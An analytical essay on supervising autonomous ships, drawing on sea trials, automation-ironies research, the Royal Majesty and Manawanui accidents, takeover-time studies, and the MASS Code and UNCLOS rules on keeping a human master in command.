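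Light traffic is therefore not enough to make a passage low-risk. The companies also need to know how far away the system can detect the smallest object it must avoid, in the worst sea and visibility the envelope allows, and to show that it can detect when it is about to leave the envelope early enough for someone to return to the bridge. DoHoon Kim, Polaris's chief operating officer, wants to use operational data to "quantitatively define the boundary between human and automated operations". Data from ordinary voyages can show how often traffic is light and how officers respond to it, but they will contain few encounters with unlit boats or people in the water.

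Michael Kei, a vice president at ABS, writes in *MASS Momentum* (2026) that the industry lacks a common benchmark for autonomous navigation systems and has paid too little attention to how people will supervise them and intervene. He also thinks traditional tests cannot cover everything a system may meet at sea, and recommends combining simulations of rare events with trials on real ships. ABS is well placed to press for this evidence, but it is also helping to develop the concept it will review, so a flag state (the country that registers a ship) would have good reason to want a second opinion.

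### What trials at sea have recorded

The most detailed results come from MEGURI 2040, the autonomous ship programme that the Nippon Foundation launched in 2020. In its first stage, six ships made trial voyages between January and March 2022. The DFFAS consortium, the predecessor of DFFAS+, installed its system on the Suzaku, a small container ship that sailed from Tokyo to the sea off Tsu-Matsusaka and back. The trial simulated unmanned operation through busy waters, including the entrance to Tokyo Bay. A transpacific trial by the Korean shipbuilder Samsung Heavy Industries in 2025 covered a much longer distance but tested something different.

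| Voyage | Distance | Actions by the system | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzaku, outward, 2022 | 207.5 nautical miles | 107 avoidance manoeuvres | System not running for 31 minutes of a voyage of 20 hours 10 minutes |
| Suzaku, return, 2022 | 216.4 nautical miles | 34 avoidance manoeuvres | System not running for 4 minutes of a voyage of 19 hours 38 minutes |
| Evergreen container ship, Oakland to Kaohsiung, 2025 | About 10,000 km | 104 guidance actions and 224 automatic control actions | No crew intervention in the adjustments for weather and route |

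On the outward voyage, Suzaku's system made an avoidance manoeuvre about every 11 minutes, in traffic far heavier than an ore carrier meets in mid-ocean. The system ran for 97.4% of that voyage and 99.7% of the return. This is the best evidence from these trials that software can handle ordinary traffic for hours at a time.

The percentages measure how long the system was running, though, not how well it chose. The DFFAS+ Consortium doesn't report passing distances or explain why the system was not running for 35 minutes. If people took over because of a difficult encounter, those minutes would be the most informative part of the trial. The 107 manoeuvres could be well-judged turns or the series of small corrections that Rule 8 discourages. Even if all 141 manoeuvres were right and each was an independent test, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2% at 95% confidence.

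The Pacific voyage provides less evidence about collision avoidance than its length suggests. According to Samsung Heavy Industries' *AI Autonomous Navigation Technology Developed by SHI Successfully Crosses the Pacific* (2025), the system analysed the weather every three hours and adjusted the ship's operation to save fuel and arrive on time. The system can also avoid collisions, but the 224 control actions the company reported are not a count of ships avoided.

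In 2022, Avikus's technology enabled the gas carrier Prism Courage to sail in autonomous mode for about half of a Pacific crossing, under what ABS calls direct supervision. This trial is closer to the route and traffic that Polaris has in mind. But because people were watching, it could not test what happens when the system has to summon an officer to an empty bridge.

### Who is on board today

Japan now has four ships from the second stage of MEGURI in commercial service. The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) describes them as operating at "Level 4". The term comes from self-driving cars and refers to automation that needs no human intervention in a designated area under certain conditions. It describes what the system can do, though a reader could easily take it to mean that the ships have no crew.

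When the passenger ferry Olympia Dream Seto became the first autonomous ship to pass inspection in Japan in December 2025, the transport ministry (MLIT) said that seafarers would always be on board for the time being. They handle radio communication and watch for lights and shapes, according to MLIT's *我が国で初めて「自動運航船」の船舶検査に合格！* (2025). Ships display these to show, for example, that they are fishing or unable to manoeuvre, which can change who must give way.

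A comparison that the ministry published before the ships entered service, MLIT's *実証運航船４隻の比較*, shows how far the systems are from watching in all directions without help:

| Ship | Commercial route | Cameras connected to the navigation system |
|---|---|---|
| Olympia Dream Seto, passenger ferry | Shin-Okayama to Tonosho | None; people do this part of the lookout |
| Genbu, new container ship | Kobe to Tokyo, with stops | All round |
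| Hokuren Maru No. 2, vehicle and cargo ship | Kushiro to Hitachi | All round |
| Mikage, container ship | Kobe to Nagoya | 180 degrees |

All four have radar and AIS, but all four were to rely on people to identify other ships' lights, shapes and light signals, and to listen for sound signals and radio calls, including distress calls. An unmanned bridge would need machines to do this or a way to pass the signals to a person. A ship that misses a distress call may leave someone without help, even if it never comes near a collision.

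The arrangements also vary by ship and over time. Genbu, which entered service on 30 January 2026, can navigate from berth to berth, but Riviera's *ClassNK awards first MASS notation to coastal container ship* reports that crew monitor the system and can take control. In the ministry's comparison, the ferry's system planned a route to avoid other ships and followed it under human supervision. The ferry's operator intends to use the autonomous functions fully once the crew know them better, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST).

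The DFFAS+ design allows for these changes. In one mode, a person is in the loop, checking the system from time to time and approving its actions. In another, the system acts alone while a person stays aware of what it is doing. In the fully autonomous mode, nobody helps handle the ship. The system moves between these modes, and down to manual steering, as the waters and conditions change. The consortium's concept for its trials was an unmanned bridge, with people still aboard who would return to normal watchkeeping in an emergency. Polaris and its partners are studying a similar arrangement, but the Japanese companies want to use theirs along the coast.

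Staff at the two shore centres supporting the Japanese ships can plan routes, monitor engines and help several ships at once, but the crews remain on board. The president of the All Japan Seamen's Union, Mitsuharu Matsuura, has welcomed the technology because he expects it to reduce workloads and make life at sea more rewarding. MLIT is studying on the ships whether it does reduce workloads, and its *第６回「自動運航船検討会」を開催します* (2026) scheduled an interim report for 5 August 2026.

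Norwegian cargo ships have followed a similar course. The electric container ship Yara Birkeland began carrying fertiliser between Herøya and Brevik in 2022 with a crew on board, and its owner planned to reduce the crew in stages. Krogness reports in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* that Marit, an electric ship built to cross the Oslofjord without a crew, still had two people on board in July 2026 while it awaited final approval. They could take control if necessary.

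Some ships operate with nobody on board, but people on land run them. Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre vessel that surveys and inspects the seabed, works under remote control. Kongsberg Maritime, which makes the technology, is also developing a shore bridge from which one crew can watch several ships. Its screens normally show only the most critical information and switch to a full view when a ship has a problem. If several ships have problems at once, another shore crew takes responsibility for some of them.

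Ocean Infinity, a marine survey company, already runs several uncrewed vessels at once on coastal surveillance in the Middle East, and operators in an onshore control centre intervene when required. "Uncrewed doesn't mean unattended," says Carsten Haagensen, who heads its data services. On its large survey operations, the company keeps a small crew on board and moves specialists ashore. Haagensen argues in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* (2026) that distance makes the work more demanding, because nobody can walk over and repair a fault, so the company must plan the recovery in advance. He does not say how many times operators intervene, which would show how much the vessels depend on them.

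None of these examples is yet a large cargo ship crossing an ocean with an empty bridge. Owners are likely to take a smaller step first. The Nippon Foundation planned to cut Genbu's lookout from two people to one, and to remove the second only later. For coastal ships of 749 gross tons and above, the DFFAS+ consortium envisages three watchkeepers instead of six, with one on each watch instead of two. That would put one person on the bridge, as on NCL Salten and Solong. The software should catch many of that person's mistakes, but it will also leave them with less to do.

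## The case that a person on standby is a weak safeguard

A watchkeeper with less to do may also become worse at the work that remains. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can. They leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people do both jobs badly, however conscientious they are.

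### Why watching and taking over are hard

Bainbridge relied on Mackworth's 1950 research on how long people can stay alert. Lars Berntzen Arholm's 2019 master's thesis, *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, describes one of the experiments. Participants watched a clock and noted each time it skipped a second, which it did at random intervals. After 30 minutes their performance dropped sharply. Bainbridge concluded that nobody can watch for rare faults much longer than that, so an alarm has to detect them, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers often make operators fill in a log to keep them attentive, but she pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

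The software's decisions are also inherently hard to check. An owner installs a collision-avoidance system because it can weigh more options than an officer, and faster, but then asks the officer to make sure it chooses well. The officer cannot repeat the calculation in time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. That is enough to catch a turn in the wrong direction in a simple crossing, but among six ships the officer may mistake a good manoeuvre for a bad one, or the reverse.

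Taking over requires skills that fade without use, such as timing a turn, and knowledge that is easy to recall only with frequent use. It also requires an up-to-date picture of the situation. Bainbridge noted that plant operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. Somebody who responds to an alarm has no such preparation. The alarm probably means that something unusual has happened, so that person needs more skill than a normal watch demands, but may have less because of a lack of practice.

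Bainbridge also suspected that the automated plants of her day depended on skills their supervisors had gained by running them by hand. The officers who now supervise autonomous ships likewise learned to avoid collisions themselves, so good results from today's trials may not last once they are replaced by supervisors who have always relied on the software.

### An argument that cuts both ways

Bainbridge still expected people to remain heavily involved in automated systems, and thought the right remedy depended on how quickly a failure develops. If there are several minutes to spare, a person can work out what is happening and shut the process down. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

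Applied to ships, Bainbridge's argument counts against relying on an officer who is nominally in charge but has nothing to do until an alarm sounds. An owner could respond by giving the officer real work, such as assessing the traffic before seeing the software's proposal, or by installing a system that can keep the ship safe without help when it reaches its limits. The argument can therefore be used to support either active watchkeeping by a human in the loop or better automation for an unmanned bridge.

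Better software can make the combination of software and supervisor less safe. Arholm cites experiments in which people detected fewer failures the more reliable the automation was. In an invented example, a system makes 20 dangerous errors a year and its supervisor catches 80% of them, leaving four. An upgrade halves the errors to ten, but because they are now rarer, the supervisor catches only half, and five get through. A further upgrade cuts the errors to two, so the ship is safer than before even if the supervisor catches neither. The middle stage is the worrying one because the software is reliable enough that people stop checking it but still makes too many errors to run without them.

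Some researchers think this approach undervalues people. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, treats human variability as an indispensable asset, without which few of the usual remedies would work. In March 2019, for example, the cruise ship Viking Sky was in a storm close to the Norwegian coast when its generators shut down automatically because lubricating oil was low. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, reconstructs the events from an interim investigation and press reports. Sheltered water was only half an hour away, but the crew could not postpone the shutdown. The engineers restarted the first generator when the ship was about a ship's length from grounding. They may have caused the problem themselves by carrying too little oil, but they could fix it because they were at work in the engine room,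 not on standby, and knew the machinery.

### Royal Majesty: 34 hours off course

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers believed it to be. No one was injured. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the trouble began less than an hour after departure, when the GPS antenna cable separated.

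The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from heading and speed alone. The autopilot could not detect the change and stopped correcting for wind and current. The ship drifted sideways at about half a mile an hour, too slowly for anyone to feel, while the map display showed it exactly on its route. The receiver, in the chart room behind the main console, sounded an alarm for one second and displayed two small abbreviations, which nobody noticed until after the grounding.

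The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, and the master visited the bridge often. But they took the hourly positions from the same failed receiver, so the plotting was much like the log that Bainbridge had described. A separate radio-navigation receiver, Loran-C, gave the correct position at the site of the grounding, but nobody had carefully compared the two. An alarm meant to detect bad GPS data never went off, because it compared the GPS position with another estimate based on the same heading and speed. Somebody had also left the depth alarm set to zero. Otherwise it would have sounded, possibly 40 minutes before the grounding.

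As the ship neared land, the chief officer identified a buoy by radar without seeing it, and it was probably the wrong one. The second officer told the master he had seen the next buoy when he had not. Lookouts reported unexpected lights and then blue and white water ahead, but the second officer did nothing.

The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, the second officer's inaction, the owner's failure to train its crews and the design of the equipment. The GPS had worked well for three and a half years, which fits Bainbridge's account of how people come to trust a system. The lookouts did see the warning signs, because their job was to watch the sea instead of a display. The NTSB also found that an autopilot that compared the two receivers and sounded an alarm when they disagreed might have prevented the accident. The grounding therefore supports both active watchkeeping and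 better automation.

### Manawanui: a crew that thought it had control

The crew of HMNZS Manawanui, a New Zealand navy survey ship, were paying attention when they lost it. On 5 October 2024 they were surveying a reef off Samoa, with 75 people on board, when the ship headed towards land and did not respond to their attempts to change direction. According to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim Court of Inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024), the crew did not realise the autopilot was still on and thought the thruster controls had failed. They took more than ten minutes to regain control, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Zealand Court of Inquiry Identifies Training in Loss of Survey Vessel*. By then the ship had grounded, and it sank the next day, after everyone had left it.

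This was a different failure from Royal Majesty's. The people on the bridge knew they had to act and did, but they were mistaken about whether they or the autopilot had control, so reacting quickly did not help. A clear indication of who or what is steering, and a habit of checking it first, would address that problem more directly than vigilance.

A well-prepared crew might not have made the same mistake. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) lists 12 contributing factors, including poor training, weak supervision and haste. Neither ship used AI, and their crews only had to know which of two modes a fairly simple device was in. A system like the Japanese DFFAS+ design, which moves between several modes as conditions change, gives people more chances to be wrong about what it is doing.

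### How long it takes to take over

Published takeover times range from seconds to minutes, largely because researchers time different things. In car research, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) defines takeover time as the interval between the system's request and the driver's first conscious input. A driver who grabs the wheel has taken over by this definition, even if they have not understood the road ahead. On Manawanui, the takeover would have counted as complete when somebody first touched the thruster controls.

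Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) ran the widest-ranging ship experiment, reported in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*. They had 32 people supervise simulated ships and varied five conditions. Each participant intervened twice. The first time, the system detected a critical event and handed over control, and the second time, the participant had to detect the event and take control unprompted.

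| Condition | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Gamers or navigators | Neither group outperformed the other |
| Passive monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | An effect on boredom, but only minor effects on performance |
| Ships supervised | One or three | Worse performance with three |
| Time available to act | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse performance with 20 seconds |
| Decision support | Available or not | Worse performance without it |

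The small effect of monitoring time is only weak evidence against Bainbridge, because the longest condition lasted 30 minutes, roughly when Mackworth's participants began to miss more signals. An officer's watch commonly lasts four hours. People who come to a laboratory to supervise a ship also expect something to happen, unlike an operator whose last real emergency was eight months ago.

The result for gamers is weak evidence that seafaring experience matters less than the unions believe. An emergency that lasts 20 or 60 seconds mostly tests how fast somebody can read a screen and use the controls, and gives little scope for the judgement that officers use when several ships meet. If the groups were equal in size, each also had only 16 people, so a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

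Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, cite earlier work that suggests takeover times of around 20 seconds or more, including experiments by Shyshova and colleagues (2024) on highly automated inland vessels, but note that these figures assume somebody is already in the control room. To study takeover by a person elsewhere on the ship, they surveyed 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge by a watchkeeper. They used these calls as a substitute because the master has to take over a ship that, from the master's point of view, has been running by itself.

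The masters said they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances. The slowest answers were 10 minutes for an emergency and 30 for a routine call. More experienced masters were no faster. For their most stressful call, the masters recalled taking 3.1 minutes on average and having 8.1 available. That is an average margin of five minutes, but a master who needed 10 minutes would have been too late if only the average time was available.

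The masters also rated the help they got during those stressful calls. Of 37 who answered, 27 found the watchkeeper's handover effective and one found it ineffective. The bridge alarms and messages were effective in 18 cases and ineffective in 11. An unmanned bridge would have no watchkeeper to explain what had happened, so the person arriving would have to depend on the alarms. That person may therefore need more than three minutes, though an operator ashore who is already at the controls may need less.

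These are also estimates from memory, and few masters would have checked the time while running to the bridge. Masters who arrived too late and lost their ships are probably less likely to answer such a survey. Wróbel and colleagues also noticed that no master mentioned fire when asked for the most frequent reasons for a call, but several named it when asked about the most stressful one. A designer who asked only about normal duties would have missed the risk of fire.

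The figures suggest that an operator following one ship from a console might respond usefully in well under a minute, while someone resting in a cabin needs several minutes. Neither figure comes from a person who has spent a year supervising a system that almost never fails.

### One operator, several ships

Much of the saving from remote operation depends on one person looking after more than one ship. MUNIN, a European research project on unmanned ships that Porathe took part in from 2013 to 2015, planned for each operator to look after six ships on the open ocean. According to Arholm, the operator would actively monitor each ship for five minutes, then passively monitor all six for 30 minutes. MUNIN did not explain how it had chosen or tested this pattern.

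Under that schedule, the operator gives each ship full attention for five minutes an hour. A ship making 12 knots travels 11 miles in the other 55 minutes. The simple crossing described at the start took 32 minutes from first detection to closest approach, so it could begin and end between two checks. The operator would depend on alarms to know about it.

Arholm tested the idea at the Dutch research institute MARIN with 13 men who had some experience of maritime navigation. Each supervised one, three or six simulated ships through four scenarios, three of which contained a deliberate incident. Those with three or six ships reported a poorer grasp of the situation and a heavier workload than those with one. The study cannot establish a safe number of ships, because each group had only four or five people and they used the first version of MARIN's interface. But its results agree with Veitch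 and colleagues' finding that people performed worse with three ships than with one.

Other trials are even smaller. *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* had six participants supervise simulated cargo ships from a prototype built on an ordinary bridge system, and concluded that problems could remain even when every component was reliable. Christensen and colleagues had five people override a real experimental vessel in a Norwegian harbour while imagining that they were responsible for ten ferries. A trial like this can help engineers improve the controls, but it cannot show whether one person could supervise ten ferries, because the other nine were imaginary and required no attention.

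### Blame without control

Critics of standby supervision also object that it is unfair to the supervisor. Blaming somebody for a collision is reasonable only if they could have recognised the danger and prevented it. An operator who gets an alarm 20 seconds before impact, about a ship they have not looked at for half an hour, may be unable to do either. Bainbridge thought standby supervision one of the worst kinds of job because it is boring, carries great responsibility, and gives people no chance to maintain the skills it requires.

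Ole Andreas Alsos, who heads a shore control laboratory at the Norwegian university NTNU, says the maritime sector tends to hold the captain responsible even when technology or organisation played a part. He and Asbjørn Lein Aalberg criticise the contract for Norway's Lavik-Oppedal ferry route in Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations?* The roads authority planned to introduce automated ferries there from autumn 2026. From 2027, at least 10% of departures, and five consecutive days, must pass without human intervention, rising to 80% of departures and 20 consecutive days by 2034. The ferry company must log every override and faces penalties of up to 240 million Norwegian kroner if it misses the targets.

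Aalberg expects crews to act when the danger is obvious. He worries about uncertain cases, when a captain only feels that something is wrong. The rule about consecutive days may make captains more hesitant, since the company could lose the whole run if one intervenes on day 19 of 20. A captain who waits and hits the quay may get the blame for waiting.

The roads authority has a good reason to count interventions. A ferry whose captain must constantly intervene is not autonomous, and the log could become some of the best evidence on how well these systems work. But once money depends on the count, a low number may mean either that the software is good or that captains are reluctant to intervene. The authority could keep the log but exempt interventions made for safety. That would be fairer to the crews and make the figures more useful.

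### Ways to make standby supervision safer

Porathe accepts most of Bainbridge's diagnosis and proposes designing for it. When an alarm sounds, his "quickly getting into the loop" display would show only the most critical information: the kind of danger the ship faces, the weather, the system's planned action, the alternatives, and a countdown until the system acts. This addresses the complaint about alarms from the masters in Wróbel and colleagues' study. But Porathe admits that the display works only if the system has interpreted the situation correctly. On Royal Majesty, it would have clearly displayed the wrong position for the ship.

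He also insists that a system should never give up control of the ship to an unprepared operator. It should always have a safe action of its own in case nobody answers, since data links fail and people leave their desks. The operator's role is then to improve on a tolerable automatic response, which is useful even if they arrive late half the time. That would be far too often if they were the only protection against a collision.

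Limiting the number of ships per operator would also help, probably more than it first appears, because overlapping demands increase faster than the number of ships. If each ship needs its operator's full attention 5% of the time, and these periods are independent, an operator with three ships would face two or more demands at once for about 10 minutes a day. With six ships, it would be about 47 minutes. The true figures could be higher because fog or a failed data link may affect several ships together. Porathe suggests varying the number of ships with the waters, down to one for mooring, and telling the system how quickly each operator is likely to respond.

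The evidence for training, the remedy everybody agrees on, is mixed. Arholm cites a maritime experiment by Pazouki and colleagues with 12 participants, in which all but one of those without specific training missed a failure that set off no alarm. Warning operators about automation bias is evidently not enough. Arholm also cites a flight-simulation study in which Skitka and colleagues taught people not to trust an automated aid completely. The participants still relied on it too much, and when it failed they did worse than people who had no aid.

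Bainbridge recommended practice instead, ideally a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or a simulator if that was impossible. Instructors cannot simulate faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted them to teach general strategies for unfamiliar problems. She also noted that the most reliable systems might need the most training, because their operators would learn little from ordinary work. This training could reduce the labour savings for which an owner bought the system. On a ship that still carries officers, the cheapest form of practice is to have them assess the traffic and choose the manoeuvres themselves for part of each watch, while the software checks their decisions.

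## The case for a human master whatever the performance

Practice, clearer displays and fewer ships per operator can all make a person a better safeguard. But some people think a ship must have a human master even if the software performs so well that it needs no safeguard, because somebody has to answer for the ship, use discretion in situations the rules don't cover, and help people in distress.

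The argument concerns command, which is separate from steering. On a conventional ship, the watchkeeper alters course for traffic while the master sleeps, and the master remains responsible. One can therefore believe that a person must always command the ship and that software may avoid collisions by itself. IMO took roughly this position in the MASS Code. Its secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said in IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) that "safety, accountability and the human element" would remain at the core of maritime operations.

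### What the law of the sea requires

The legal basis for the argument is the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), the 1982 treaty that sets out states' rights and duties at sea. Article 94, as reproduced by the Philippine maritime institute IMOA, requires every flag state to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over its ships. Its duties include ensuring that each ship is in the charge of a master and officers with suitable qualifications, particularly in seamanship, navigation, communications and marine engineering. The crew's qualifications and numbers must also suit the ship's type, size, machinery and equipment.

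A flag state could argue that a highly automated ship needs no crew on board. It would be harder to argue that the ship needs no master, since software is not certified in seamanship. But Article 94 of UNCLOS does not say where the master must be. Gustavo Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, argues that command under UNCLOS depends on whether the flag state's arrangements produce qualified and effective control, not on whether it is exercised from the bridge.

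Under Article 97, the flag state or the master's own country may prosecute the master after a collision on the high seas, and the state that issued the master's certificate may withdraw it. A master who takes a reckless risk can therefore lose their career. Software cannot be punished in a comparable way, although a court can still fine the company that owns the ship.

If fining the company is enough, answerability alone does not require a master. A better reason to require one is that a master can refuse an order. Under the principle of overriding authority, which IMO keeps in the MASS Code, a master may put safety and the environment before the company's instructions. An owner who wants a ship to sail into a storm has to persuade the master. If software alone were in command, the owner could try to send the ship by changing a setting, and the flag state might not find out until later.

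This reason holds however well the software avoids collisions, but it depends on the master's independence, which may be weaker in an office near the managers who want the cargo delivered. States wrote UNCLOS for ships with crews and could agree to change it, so none of these articles settles what the law should be in future.

### Discretion and people in distress

Under Article 98 of UNCLOS, states must require their masters to help anyone they find in danger of being lost at sea, to go to the rescue of people in distress "with all possible speed", and, after a collision, to help the other ship and the people on it. Masters need not put their own ship, crew or passengers in serious danger, and they have to go to a rescue only where that "may reasonably be expected". Tomas Heidar, a specialist in the law of the sea, points out that UNCLOS places this duty on the state, not directly on the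 master. The master has to balance the needs of the people in distress against the safety of those on board.

Suppose a ship is six hours from a sinking fishing boat in heavy weather. Another ship is four hours away, but nobody on it has answered the radio. The master has to decide whether to turn back, how hard to drive the ship and how much danger the crew should accept. Software might estimate the chances better than the master could. Supporters of human command can reply that someone who risks some people's lives to save others should be able to justify the choice to both groups. But if software made these choices better, more people would die if they were left to the master, and a good justification afterwards would do little to make up for those deaths. The master's discretion is therefore a weaker reason for permanent human command than the power to refuse an owner's order.

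The duty to rescue is much older than UNCLOS. Jason Halog, in *(No) Help in Sight*, traces it to the 19th century and cites a 1910 treaty that obliged masters to help everybody in danger at sea, "even though an enemy". An Italian court later held the duty so fundamental that two states could not set it aside by agreement.

Some lawyers argue that nobody can reasonably expect a rescue from a ship without a crew. Halog, of the German Aerospace Center, disagrees. He argues that a duty to rescue people implies a duty to prepare for it, because the rule would otherwise have no effect. An uncrewed ship could have equipment that lets people climb aboard, a shelter with food, water and basic medical supplies, and a way to take them to land. The ship could not offer treatment by trained staff. Halog thinks the main obstacle is cost, not technology.

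IMO's safety committee decided in June 2025 that unmanned ships should be able to assist people in distress, according to Marine Link's *Autonomous Ships Must Have Search and Rescue Capabilities* (2025). The adopted Code calls for a rescue plan for each ship, rescue equipment that works safely without a crew, and safe accommodation for survivors. In the draft that Halog analysed, the equipment and accommodation were "expected performances", IMO's term for the detailed ways of meeting a requirement, but IMO made them requirements in the final text.

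However, these provisions make a stronger case for rescue equipment than for a human master. A master ashore who sees someone in the water on camera can stop the ship, but a person too cold to hold a ladder needs someone or something on board to lift them out.

### What the MASS Code asks of people

IMO's main provisions on human oversight and command are spread over three chapters of the Code:

| Subject | What IMO asks for | Paragraph |
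|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Crew and remote operators who manage the ship can understand the system's outputs, supervise it, verify its decisions "as appropriate", and intervene or override it | 8.7.1 |
| Readiness | They are "always" able and prepared to take over autonomous functions without risk to the outcome | 8.7.2 |
| Command | A human master is responsible in every mode of operation and has the means to intervene | 8.7.3 |
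| Time and information | Crew or remote operators have ample time and enough information to understand the situation and take control | 8.7.4 |
| Location | The master is on board whenever anyone else is | 14.2.1.12 |
| Voyage plan | The system cannot use or change the plan until the master has checked and approved it | 16.4.1 |
| Override | The means of override is simple, independent of the system and immediate | 16.5 |

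The voyage plan is the only navigational decision on this list that needs approval in advance. For collision avoidance, IMO wants changes of course and speed to be timely, reflect an assessment of the risk and avoid creating another intolerable danger. It does not ask anyone to approve them, so people may be on the loop for individual manoeuvres. The British union motion is much stricter, because under it a qualified person would approve every safety-critical decision.

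The boundary between the plan and a manoeuvre is less clear than the table suggests. Take the 40-degree turn in the crossing encounter described at the start. If the ship held its new course for 15 minutes at 12 knots, it would travel 3 miles and end up

3 × sin 40° ≈ 1.9 miles

to the right of its planned track. IMO expects the system to follow the route within predefined limits, and to alert the master if circumstances make it necessary to deviate from the plan. With a limit of two miles, the system could complete the turn without an alert. With a limit of one mile, it would have to alert the master, and a cautious flag state might treat the detour as a change to the plan that needs approval. IMO sets no figure, so the owner and the flag state can decide how closely to involve the master by choosing this one number.

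Depending on how a ship operates, its flag state can also agree to waive the Code's chapters on navigation and rescue, which include approval of the voyage plan and the override. The provisions on oversight and manning apply to every ship under the Code, and a waiver would not release the state from its duties under UNCLOS.

Other provisions deal with problems that earlier accidents and experiments exposed. The master should receive alerts at all times, and people should be able to take control in an emergency and keep it until the emergency ends. Watchkeeping duties should keep people attentive, which Bainbridge thought standby supervision failed to do, but IMO does not explain how. For remote operation, the ship and the control centre should both clearly show which location has control, and no two locations should have control at once. A similar display for the autopilot might have helped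 the crew of Manawanui.

### Where the master has to be

The master may work from a remote operations centre only if nobody is on board the ship. Germany and its co-sponsors proposed this rule in 2025, and IMO adopted it almost word for word. Owners might otherwise like to keep a few engineers on board to look after the machinery while the master stays ashore. Under the rule, such a ship would need a master on board even if software made every collision-avoidance decision.

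Read literally, the rule also means that if an empty ship picked up survivors, it would have people on board and so the master should be there too. IMO can't have intended this, because it also asks for a way for survivors to communicate with the remote operations centre, but the final text contains no exception for them.

On a conventional ship, one person normally commands for the whole voyage. When masters work ashore, the Code allows several to share a voyage, as long as only one is responsible at any time. If three masters each worked eight hours a day, a 20-day crossing would involve about 60 changes of command. IMO wants each incoming master to have enough time to understand the situation and become familiar with the ship. Even so, a bad decision by one master could cause an accident under the next, making it harder to say who should answer for it.

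IMO has not settled whether one master may command several ships at once. According to the German draft, an IMO working group had supported the idea in principle, but nobody had yet discussed the conditions in detail. If one master commanded six ships, each ship would still have a human master, but that master might have little time to use the discretion that supporters of human command value.

### Which ships the Code covers, and who pays

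The Code applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). It covers functions for which the flag state considers existing rules impracticable or insufficient. IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller ships as far as practicable. The Code does not cover warships, high-speed cargo craft or passenger ships, so it does not protect a ferry captain who has to decide whether to override the system.

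The Code is also voluntary, and its provisions are worded as what people "should" do. UNCLOS binds the states that have joined it, but it contains much less on how to supervise software. An owner could comply with UNCLOS by naming a qualified master and still give that master a poor display and a slow override. Until the Code becomes binding, the flag state has to prevent this.

The Code also does not settle who is liable for an accident, according to da Luz. Suppose an engineer's mistake in the planner's scoring rules makes a ship turn the wrong way, and the master ashore overrides the planner too late. The Code makes the master responsible for the ship's safe operation, but leaves open whether the master, the owner or the software company must pay for the damage.

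Existing liability law is not ready for ships without a human master either. The law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper says in *Act now, not later* that the rules for attributing fault in a collision assume a human decision-maker. Hill Dickinson, another law firm, makes a similar point in *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping* about liability treaties, which assume a human master in command and a crew working on board. It suggests that companies could allocate the risk in their contracts. A contract may settle whether the owner or the charterer pays, but the crew of a fishing boat that their ship sinks would not be a party to it.

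Keeping a person in command can make older rules easier to apply. Shani Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, gives the example of pollution, which UNCLOS defines as caused by people. If software alone caused an oil spill, a state might argue that its duty to prevent pollution from the use of technology did not apply. That argument seems weak, since people built the ship and sent it to sea, and Friedman notes that states have a separate duty to prevent pollution from ships. A human master would weaken it further, but the problem is as much a reason to fix the definition as to keep a master.

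### Whether "autonomous" and "always prepared" fit together

Friedman's main criticism, published by the National University of Singapore's Centre for International Law in June 2026, is that the Code seems to contradict itself by describing functions that work without people and then requiring people to oversee and control them. She therefore doubts that any function could be completely autonomous in practice.

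She was working from a draft because the final text was not yet public. IACS's *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), a submission by classification societies and three governments, reproduced a draft that defined autonomous equipment as "controlled by automation without human assistance". In the final text, such equipment can "determine control action(s) without human intervention" under specified conditions. IMO also added decision-making to its definition of a control action. The new wording makes it clearer that software may decide. It describes what the equipment can do without ruling out supervision, just as a lift can work without an attendant while a guard watches it on a camera.

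Supporters of the Code can add that IMO chose these limits deliberately. Its earlier review, described in IMO's *Autonomous shipping*, had identified the meaning of "master" and "crew" on ships without seafarers as a high-priority issue. Human oversight was an objective in the February 2026 draft and remains one in the final text. Kei, the ABS vice president, likewise describes autonomy as a continuum that still relies on people, on board or ashore. On this view, a ship can have autonomous functions and still always have a person in charge.

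This answers the charge of contradiction but leaves open how long the limits should last. IMO requires people to be ready to take over because operating a ship without any human interaction "has limitations". If engineers removed those limitations, the reason would disappear, so this requirement belongs with the arguments that AI is not yet ready to operate alone. The requirement for a human master comes with no such explanation and applies "regardless of the mode of operation", so it supports human command however well the AI performs.

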